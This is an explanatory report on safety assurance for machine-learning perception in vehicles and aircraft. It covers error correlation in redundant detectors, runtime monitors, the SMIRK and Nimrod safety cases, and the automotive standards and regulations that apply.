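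Signs that are merely difficult for the detector can also use up the budget. The table assumes that the detector misses 10% of images of all other signs, and that misses are independent within each approach.

| Share of images missed at a difficult sign | Chance that the system loses the sign | Largest share of such signs within the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9% | 1 in 260 |
| 50% | 39% | 1 in 2,600 |
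| 85% | 99.5% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 6,700 |

The six-of-twelve rule almost eliminates scattered misses, but it also causes the system to almost always lose a sign that the detector usually misses. The stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier in 84.8% of video frames would fall in the third row if they worked as well on this detector.

Pai admits that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial formula's assumption of independence. Pai's main defence is that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component on real, correlated sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between ideal behaviour and the worst case, so requirements derived from them are the minimum tolerable.

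The second argument is weak because a real detector's misses may be closer to the worst case than random misses are. A detector that misses 1% of signs in every image, and each of the other signs in 9% of its images, meets the requirement of 0.1 per image but loses 50 times as many signs as the objective allows. The main defence is sound as long as the engineers count lost signs as well as measuring the miss rate per image.

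Counting lost signs need not take much more effort, because independent samples have to come from different approaches anyway and the team could record each approach in full. By the formula for error-free runs, about 34,500 approaches without a lost sign would show with 99.9% confidence that the system meets its objective, regardless of how misses cluster within an approach.

None of this covers attacks. Pai leaves robustness for later work and suggests allotting it part of the permitted error rate per image. But that rate is an average over all signs, so one altered sign at one airport would barely change it.

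### How long an object stays missing

Cars have a similar problem with objects that they must follow over time. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with the harmless cases, in which a detector misses an object in one frame but finds it in the frames before and after. A *tracker*, the software that links detections into paths, can fill such a gap using earlier detections.

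A tracker cannot make up for longer gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the probability of missing 14 frames in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if it misses the car because of the car's colour or the light, the misses share a cause, and 14 in a row can be much more likely.

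A tracker that assumes a detector's misses are independent can also underestimate the probability that an object exists. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a distant black car that a laser-based detector misses for three time steps. Before the misses, the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. If it assumes that the detector misses 5% of the time at random, three misses in a row would be so unlikely with a car present that the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability is still 87.5%. The tracker that allowed for persistent misses performed better with all three detectors they tried.

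*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulations that the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In Tempe, Uber's software similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed the pedestrian's label.

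A safety argument therefore needs a limit on dangerous sequences of errors, but developers mostly measure errors in single frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula to connect the two. The formula can vary with conditions, since misses may cluster more in fog than in clear weather.

Even a long miss doesn't always cause an accident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models road junctions where an accident also requires the driving software to fail, and the software's failure rate mattered far more than anything else. But some of the experiments assumed a failure rate of only 0.001 after a perception failure, which is optimistic for a car that has no other way of knowing about the hazard.

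### What a second detector is worth

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to add another one. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines how much testing this would save for a driverless car. Germany had one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. In the paper's most favourable scenario, driving must be ten times as safe, and half of the remaining risk is reserved for faults outside perception, so perception may cause one death per 5 billion kilometres. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 15 billion kilometres without a death. At one labelled picture every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion pictures, which would cost at least €1.16 trillion to label.

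Now suppose the car has two perception systems, either of which can prevent the accident alone. If they fail independently, each may fail once in 71,000 kilometres, because the chance that both fail in the same kilometre is the square of that rate. Testing the two separately takes 52.2 million pictures. But if their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together, the probability that both fail is about

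$$p^2+\rho p.$$

If the failures of two systems have a correlation of $\rho=0.01$, and each system fails once in 71,000 kilometres, they fail together once in 7 million kilometres, compared with once in 5 billion if their failures were independent. To meet the target of one joint failure in 5 billion kilometres, each system may fail only once in 50 million kilometres, so using two systems loosens the requirement on each by a factor of about 100 instead of about 70,000.

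| Perception systems | Labelled pictures needed, most favourable scenario |
|---|---|
| One | 1.5 trillion |
| Two, independent | 52.2 million |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 36.9 billion |
| Three, independent | 1.54 million |
| Three, correlation 0.01 | 5.04 billion |

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that showing the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Engineers therefore get the saving only if they have some other good reason to believe in independence.

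The measured correlations were much higher than 0.01. Two small networks trained on the same pictures had error correlations of about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training them on separate halves of the data reduced these to 0.58 and 0.65. Giving the networks different designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Penalizing them for making the same mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3 on letters, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. The most successful method, which gave an average correlation of about 0.25, was to show each of five networks a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors.

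These experiments used small images and simple networks, so the figures may not apply to a classifier in a car. Wrong labels may also account for some of the correlation. Still, 0.25 is 25 times a correlation that is enough to invalidate the calculation.

### Common causes

A *common-cause failure* is a set of failures that occur together because they have the same cause. Engineers try to prevent it by making duplicate parts as different as possible. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a system that reads airport signs. The system uses two networks of different design, built by different people in different programming languages and trained on pictures from different flight simulators. A comparator passes on the result only if both networks name the same sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. Dmitriev and colleagues set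 the required overlap low enough to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

They base their case for independence on these differences in design. They measured how far the two boxes overlap, but that doesn't measure how often both networks miss the same sign. Both sets of pictures also had to meet the same written requirements, which list rain, snow and fog but not glare or damaged signs. A condition missing from the requirements may be missing from both sets, however different the simulators are.

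The comparator also handles wrongly reported signs better than missed ones. It blocks a wrong sign that only one network reports. If one network misses a real sign, the comparator blocks the other's correct answer, and if both miss it, their outputs agree and the comparator blocks nothing. A system that must not miss signs could instead raise the alarm when either network detects one, but this would cause more false alarms.

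Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure than sensors of the same kind. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances. But software can freeze or delay data from several sensors before the car combines it, and bad calibration can misalign the sensors while each one appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensing principles can reduce the influence of common causes but not remove it.

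Sensors with different weaknesses can also fail together. In an example from *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), one sensor does badly when something hides the object and the other does badly in dense traffic, which is also when other vehicles are most likely to hide an object. Radar is little help with traffic signs because it can't read them. A map combined with a position sensor is a more independent source, as long as the map is up to date.

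An attacker can deliberately make two detectors fail together by putting a bag over a sign or using a pattern that transfers between networks. Low correlation between their errors in ordinary driving is therefore no evidence that they would withstand an attack.

### Monitors that reject images

Instead of adding a second detector, engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each image or answer during use and rejects those it considers unsafe. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft:

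- A design-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal landing.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training pictures.
- A model monitor compares the network's internal values with those it had during correct detections.

The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors and missed the rest, which affected 10.5% of all pictures. But they also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all pictures, which is 39% of those the network handled correctly.

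Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their figures support a harsher conclusion. The monitors rejected 40.8% of all pictures and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting as many pictures at random would have caught 41%. The unfamiliar-input monitor alone was hardly better than chance. Even among the pictures the monitors accepted, the error rate was 17.7%.

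The monitor did much better on pictures that the team had deliberately degraded. With heavy noise, the network failed on 81.6% of pictures, and the monitor rejected every picture. The monitor was much less useful with medium frosted-glass blur, where the network failed on 38.6% of pictures and the monitor caught less than a sixth of the failures.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports the same weakness in a detector of people. On ordinary photographs, three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs scored 52% to 54% at telling photographs with a missed person from the rest, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and photographs of such people are not unfamiliar inputs.

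Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor learns from examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the picture from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It scored 92.9% on the same scale. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raised the share of people found in accepted photographs from 64.3% to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose less, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attacker could design changes that fool both the detector and DINO.

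A system can also monitor the causes of persistent misses. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a fault tree to find conditions, such as fog or poor light, that could make a self-parking car miss a pedestrian. The car measures these conditions as it drives and lowers its estimate of the detector's reliability when they make a miss more likely. This could warn of glare before the misses begin, but not of a sticker, which changes none of the measured conditions.

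The braking aid illustrates how good a monitor has to be. If the detector misses one in 1,000 signs in every image of them, the monitor must catch at least 85% of those signs for the system to meet its objective again. It must also raise few false alarms, because a crew warned on every third approach that the aid may be unreliable will soon ignore the warnings.

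## How is a safety case for a perception system argued?

In a safety case, the developer sets out the argument that the whole system is safe, using results such as a detector's miss rate, a fault tree and a monitor's false-alarm rate, so that regulators and others can check the reasoning. SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator, has one of the few complete public safety cases for a machine-learning component. Its developers concluded that it met all its requirements, but by their own figures it failed one as originally written and probably missed one kind of pedestrian more often than the general limit allows.

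### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop". Evidence is something that people can examine and trust, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A report that a detector found 95% of stop signs doesn't support the claim about stopping in time until someone explains why the test pictures resemble what the car will encounter, and why 95% is enough.

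Engineers often draw the reasoning as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the way the writer splits a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a "solution", GSN's name for an item of evidence. Boxes at the side give the context, the assumptions and the justifications. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. In outline, a very small diagram might read:

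- Goal: the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop.
  - Context: public roads in the UK, at up to 60 mph.
  - Strategy: treat clear weather and fog separately.
    - Goal: it does so in clear weather. Solution: results from 30,000 randomly chosen signs.
    - Goal: it does so in fog. No solution yet.

The diagram shows that the goal about fog has no support, but readers have to notice for themselves that snow is missing.

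Engineers also reuse GSN diagrams as patterns, with blanks for each system's details. This saves work and spreads good practice, but an argument that suits one system may be dangerously wrong for another.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, includes a pattern for each of its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the stages using the example of a stop-sign detector for a driverless car.

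1. Scoping. The developers must show which safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what environment. The example detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Requirements. They must show that they have turned these requirements into scores they can measure on a model, without losing the original meaning. In the example, the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes. The detector has to reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
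3. Data. They must show that their pictures are relevant, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. The example pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK doesn't use. It also adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain because it has too few real ones.
4. Learning. They must justify their choice of model and training method, and show that the model meets its requirements on an internal test set.
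5. Verification. They must show that the model still meets them on data that played no part in development. Whoever collects this data should look for difficult but realistic cases. Mathematical proofs can add support where they are feasible.
6. Deployment. They must show that the component works on the car's own computer, and that somebody will notice if the assumptions stop holding. The example car stores the network's weights less precisely than the development computer did, so the engineers have to repeat their tests on it.

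Safety requirements are hard to translate into model scores. Each condition in the example has three or four levels, such as no, light, medium and heavy rain, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need pictures of every combination that can occur. A mean average precision of 0.90 also doesn't guarantee that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames, so Paterson and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that their threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Even then, as with the aircraft braking aid, a good average over frames can include signs that the detector misses every time. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the questions that AMLAS leaves open.

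Developers may also have to return to the first stage because of problems found in use. One team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had not foreseen this hazard and had to revise its hazard analysis.

### SMIRK and its empty country road

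*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes what its ten authors believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not helped create it. They work for a Swedish research institute and several engineering companies, and they published the software, the pictures and the safety case. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera picture to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. When the network finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles those in the training pictures. Simple rules then reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

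The team deliberately kept the operational design domain very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. No dirt reaches the sensors.

The SMIRK team identified two hazards in a workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may well die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, the driver can do almost nothing, and this can also be fatal. The team therefore set limits on both kinds of error.

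Even this small system needed 34 documents, data sets and other items:

| Kind of item | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and requirements | 7 | The design domain, the limits on errors |
| Data, model and development records | 6 | Three sets of pictures, the trained network |
| Reviews, test scenarios and results | 9 | Inspections of documents, independent tests, a log of known errors |
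| Argument patterns and completed arguments | 12 | One of each for every stage |

Nearly all the support for SMIRK's performance comes from the nine items in the third row, so the 34 items are not 34 independent reasons to believe that SMIRK is safe.

### What the tests found

Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated pictures. These showed three human figures that had not appeared in training (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker), as well as cubes and pyramids, which SMIRK should ignore.

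| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

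The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. The slowest response took 52 milliseconds, about half the permitted time.

SMIRK failed the requirement in the last row of the table. The team wrote that 99% of five-picture sequences must contain no more than one miss. When it checked the results, it allowed up to 3% of sequences to contain more than one, and so recorded SMIRK's 2.3% as a pass. The paper doesn't explain the change, which may be a slip.

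The misses also came in runs. In pictures with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the complete component missed the pedestrian 1.9% of the time. If these misses had been independent, 0.34% of the sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was about seven times as high.

The check for unfamiliar objects caused 2,762 of the 2,972 misses within 80 metres. Of these, 2,546 were pictures of the construction worker, all taken from less than 50 metres away. The team doesn't say how many pictures show him at that range, but if the number is similar to the child's, about 31,000, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them. A likely reason is that the network had learned what pedestrians look like from three figures in casual and business clothes.

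The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so SMIRK formally meets it. But SMIRK must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and its miss rate of 8% for one figure, compared with less than 1% for the child, is evidence that it doesn't. The team separately checked only the child, who had the most misses overall. Most of those misses were beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply.

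### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

The check for unfamiliar objects uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures like those in its training set more accurately than other pictures. If the average squared difference between the original and the copy is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera picture. It could recognise large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road altered too little of the picture to stand out. The team got better results by cutting out the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape. The check was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK skips it for objects less than 10 metres away.

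The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the check reduced them to well below the limit. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for each false detection removed. This trade-off may be reasonable in SMIRK, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian but can't prevent ghost braking, but it would be hard to defend in a driverless car. SMIRK also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one bad picture of a real person can prevent braking for that person for the rest of the approach.

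### Tests of the whole system and the team's lessons

The team reduced 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25 that covered every pair of conditions, for example a child together with a fast car. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit her before slowing noticeably. In the other, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. These tests show that the parts work together but provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample from use, detecting the pedestrian in all of them would rule out only failure rates above 11%.

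The team's main warning is that a simulated road contains only what somebody puts there, so the network's images included hardly any of the bushes, bins and animals that a real camera would record. The network learned to tell simple shapes from people only after the team added pictures of cylinders to its training data. The team also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all simple shapes another, which may have affected the results.

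Some of the test terms confused the team. If the detector drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one, the test counted it as a false positive, even when the box contained part of a real pedestrian. Braking would have been the right response to many of these "false" detections. The team therefore used the term "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking by the whole system, and recommended that other projects train their staff in these definitions.

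The companies involved were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, so the team mostly removed the records of which company had done what. This compromise is awkward for a safety case because a reader may want to know who vouches for each piece of evidence.

### Deliberate attacks on SMIRK

The safety case contains no claim about attackers. The team followed ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. According to the team, the standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so they gave security a low priority. If a pattern on a jacket hid its wearer from the network, that would not contradict anything in the case.

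Since SMIRK doesn't brake for unfamiliar objects, an attacker might keep it from braking for a person by making the person look odd enough, without having to fool the pedestrian detector.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard's reasoning to describe attacks. A particular condition on the road triggers a weakness in the network, the network gives a wrong output, and the car may then behave dangerously. In one of the paper's examples, the condition is an adversarial patch that causes the network to miss a stop sign. This is a sensible way to describe how an attack causes harm, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

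### Breaking up a robustness claim

"The pedestrian detector is robust" is too vague to support with evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, suggest writing such claims as a contract. If an input $x$ satisfies certain assumptions $A$, for example that a pedestrian is within 80 metres and at most half hidden, then the output must satisfy a guarantee $G$, such as finding the pedestrian. The developers measure some quantity $E$ on a sample $S$ of pictures and compare it with a target $T$. They then have to justify the step

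$$E(S)\ge T\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\,[\,G(x,f(x))\mid A(x)\,]\ge c,$$

where $c$ is the required probability. The arrow stands for a judgement and not a logical proof. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls it a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible by combining different kinds of evidence.

Burton and colleagues ask of any piece of evidence whether the test can reveal the faults that matter, whether the measured quantity has a known connection with the required performance, whether the sample represents the conditions of use, and whether the result can support conclusions about situations that nobody thought of. By these standards, an ordinary test set is relevant but often has the same gaps as the training data. A search for misclassified images close to particular pictures can be exhaustive within its limits,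 but its connection with performance on the road is unclear.

Developers can improve a test set by examining what individual parts of the network respond to. In an experiment on 383 street photographs, Burton and colleagues covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian and looked at how these parts responded. One part responded in 84.6% of cases when the lower body was visible and in 5% when it was covered, so it evidently responds to legs or something near them. This is a good reason to test the detector on people whose legs are hidden separately from people whose upper bodies are hidden, though it doesn't show that the detector misses the first group.

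Failures by chance and failures by attack need separate branches in the argument. For a driverless car, a manufacturer could break up the claim like this:

| Risk | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The list of natural disturbances covers the design domain | Hazard analysis, pictures from real driving | Conditions that nobody thought of |
| Chance | The detector finds enough pedestrians under each disturbance | Random samples from each condition | Too few pictures of rare conditions |
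| Chance | Misses rarely last long enough to cause a collision | Complete recordings of approaches to pedestrians | Lasting causes such as glare |
| Attack | The threat model includes the attackers who matter | Threat analysis | New motives and methods |
| Attack | These attackers can't hide a pedestrian for long enough | Independent attacks on the software and on real roads, proofs for small changes | A better attack |
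| Attack | If they do, the rest of the car prevents the collision | Tests in which the camera's answer is deliberately wrong | An attack that fools the other sensors too |

Each sub-claim needs a number. "Long enough" depends on the car's speed and brakes, and "enough pedestrians" depends on how many misses the rest of the car can handle. Burton points out that software can filter out many false detections later but may have no data from which to recover a missed pedestrian. Developers may therefore accept more false detections to reduce misses. The SMIRK team's check for unfamiliar objects did the opposite, reducing false detections but increasing misses.

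Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, assess both the safety and the security of a camera system. For safety, they rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control. For security, they rate the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. One limitation they cover is lack of robustness, where they rate the risk as high for all three attacks they consider: an object that adds misleading patterns to the camera picture, manipulated pictures in the training data, and a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road.

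An attacker may act long before the car is on the road, as with the manipulated training pictures. None of the last three rows in the breakdown would cover this unless the threat model included it. If it did, the manufacturer would also need evidence about where its training pictures came from and who could alter them.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Their safety analysis also mixes the risk from natural disturbances with the risk from attacks. Its only robustness hazard is a crafted attack, yet the method requires a rating of how often the situation occurs, and attacks have no stable frequency. They cover bad weather under a different weakness, the failure to generalise. It seems better to use frequency ratings only for natural disturbances and leave attacks to the security analysis, as long as one safety case contains both.

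### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

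The Nimrod Review found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. The review also criticised military safety cases in general as too long, too hard to read and too often written by outside consultants whose work then went unused.

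Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, which is a deeper problem than poor work. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

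SMIRK's case has some features that one would expect from Leveson's argument. The team relaxed a limit without comment and recorded a pass, and it did not investigate why one figure, a construction worker, accounted for most of the misses. These may be ordinary mistakes, and the team was unusually open about its data, but people who had expected SMIRK to fail would probably have investigated that figure. Parts of the case also resemble paperwork. The summary of each completed argument is little more than a list of documents, although the surrounding text gives some of the reasoning.

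### What defenders reply, and what the evidence supports

In the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to change what their writers look for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed much of GSN, had already described similar failings in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). They include documents that nobody uses and diagrams that look more convincing than the reasoning in them. Kelly saw these failings as reasons to write and review safety cases better.

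Defenders of safety cases also point out that a regulator's fixed list of tests and procedures depends on an argument too. Somebody has to believe that following the list makes the product safe, but the reasons may not be written down. Richard Hawkins and colleagues compared the two approaches on an aircraft's wheel-braking software in 2013 and concluded that they complement each other. There is less experience to base a fixed list on for image classifiers, which strengthens the case for explicit reasoning.

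Independent reviewers can reduce confirmation bias if they have the time and authority to look for failures. Some defenders of safety cases also want the writers to record specific reasons to doubt each claim. Defenders who propose these remedies accept much of Leveson's criticism. Both remedies add a deliberate search for evidence against safety, which a safety case doesn't automatically include.

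There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases for offshore installations, and serious oil and gas leaks became less common over the following decades. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and working practices, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

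Studies of safety cases are not very reassuring. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two about air traffic and one about nuclear waste, and found faulty reasoning in all of them. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart and colleagues reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases, along with evidence for and against each. No controlled study seems to have compared similar projects with and without a safety case.

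The best-supported benefit of a written safety case is the modest one of letting other people find mistakes. The SMIRK team published its requirements alongside its results, so an outsider can discover the relaxed limit and the missed construction worker with simple arithmetic. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases in this detail, so for most products, finding mistakes depends on how much the regulator or an independent assessor can see.

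## What do standards and regulators require before deployment?

The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a safety case but do not set a permitted failure rate. Aviation regulators set a permitted rate for each severity of failure, but instead of a safety case they mostly ask developers to show that they have met a long list of objectives. Unlike these rules, standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. None of the rules or standards compared here states what share of attacked images a classifier must label correctly.

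| Sector | Safety case? | Failure rate? | Deliberate attacks? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, UN rules of 2026 | Yes | No single figure; at least as safe as a competent, careful human driver | Through cybersecurity requirements | Approval authority or designated assessor |
| Aircraft in the EU | Usually evidence against listed objectives | Yes, by severity of the failure | Yes, in the proposed approach to machine learning | EASA, the aviation regulator |
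| Trains in the EU | Yes, for signalling and similar systems | Depends on the method the developer chooses | Mainly in separate security standards | Independent assessor and rail authority |
| Medical imaging in the US | Not in general | Agreed for each device | Yes, in draft guidance | FDA, the medical regulator |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | No, but technical documentation | No; the provider declares the accuracy | Yes, adversarial examples by name | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product |

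### Four standards for cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard that SMIRK's developers followed, covers hazards that arise without such a fault. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger a weakness, such as a low sun, and reduce the risk from those they find. They then have to argue that the dangerous situations they haven't found are rare enough. The developer decides how rare is rare enough and derives a test target from that, such as a number of kilometres without a certain kind of error. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these two standards as insufficient for highly automated cars and supplements them with two newer ones.

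ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements for AI in mass-produced vehicles. It has a chapter on assurance arguments, including the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and requires developers to re-evaluate their argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which committees can produce faster than a full standard, and already lists it for revision.

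The document covers dangers from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It doesn't list attackers as a separate source of danger, although a sticker that hides a sign does cause an inadequate output. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the document recommends robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data.

The American standard UL 4600 goes furthest in requiring a safety case. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), calls for a case built from claims and lists many topics for developers to consider. The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

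UL 4600 contains no driving test. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, a safety engineer, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe what the case must look like, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Its topic lists help developers catch omissions. A team that has forgotten snow will find weather on the list, but the list doesn't specify how many snowy pictures to test. Pavlitska and colleagues note that UL 4600 names the adversarial weaknesses of neural networks, so a developer who follows it has to address them in some way.

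ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers cybersecurity, requires engineers to list what an attacker might want to damage or control, describe how the attack could happen, and rate its impact and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. The standard also requires a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of a safety case.

| Standard | Argument | Numerical target | Attacks | Who judges |
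|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | That the remaining risk is acceptable | Set by the developer | Outside its scope | The developer and its customers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for the AI system | Set by the developer | Robustness, but no attacker in the scope | The developer and its customers |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Set by the developer | Adversarial weaknesses named | An independent assessor |
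| ISO/SAE 21434 | A cybersecurity case | None; ratings of impact and feasibility | Yes, on the vehicle's systems | The developer's assessor |

A regulator can change the last column by asking to see the same documents before it approves a vehicle.

### The new UN rules and national law

The UN forum adopted two texts with the same technical basis because its members belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. If one of them approves a vehicle, the others accept the approval. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides for itself whether to turn the template into law.

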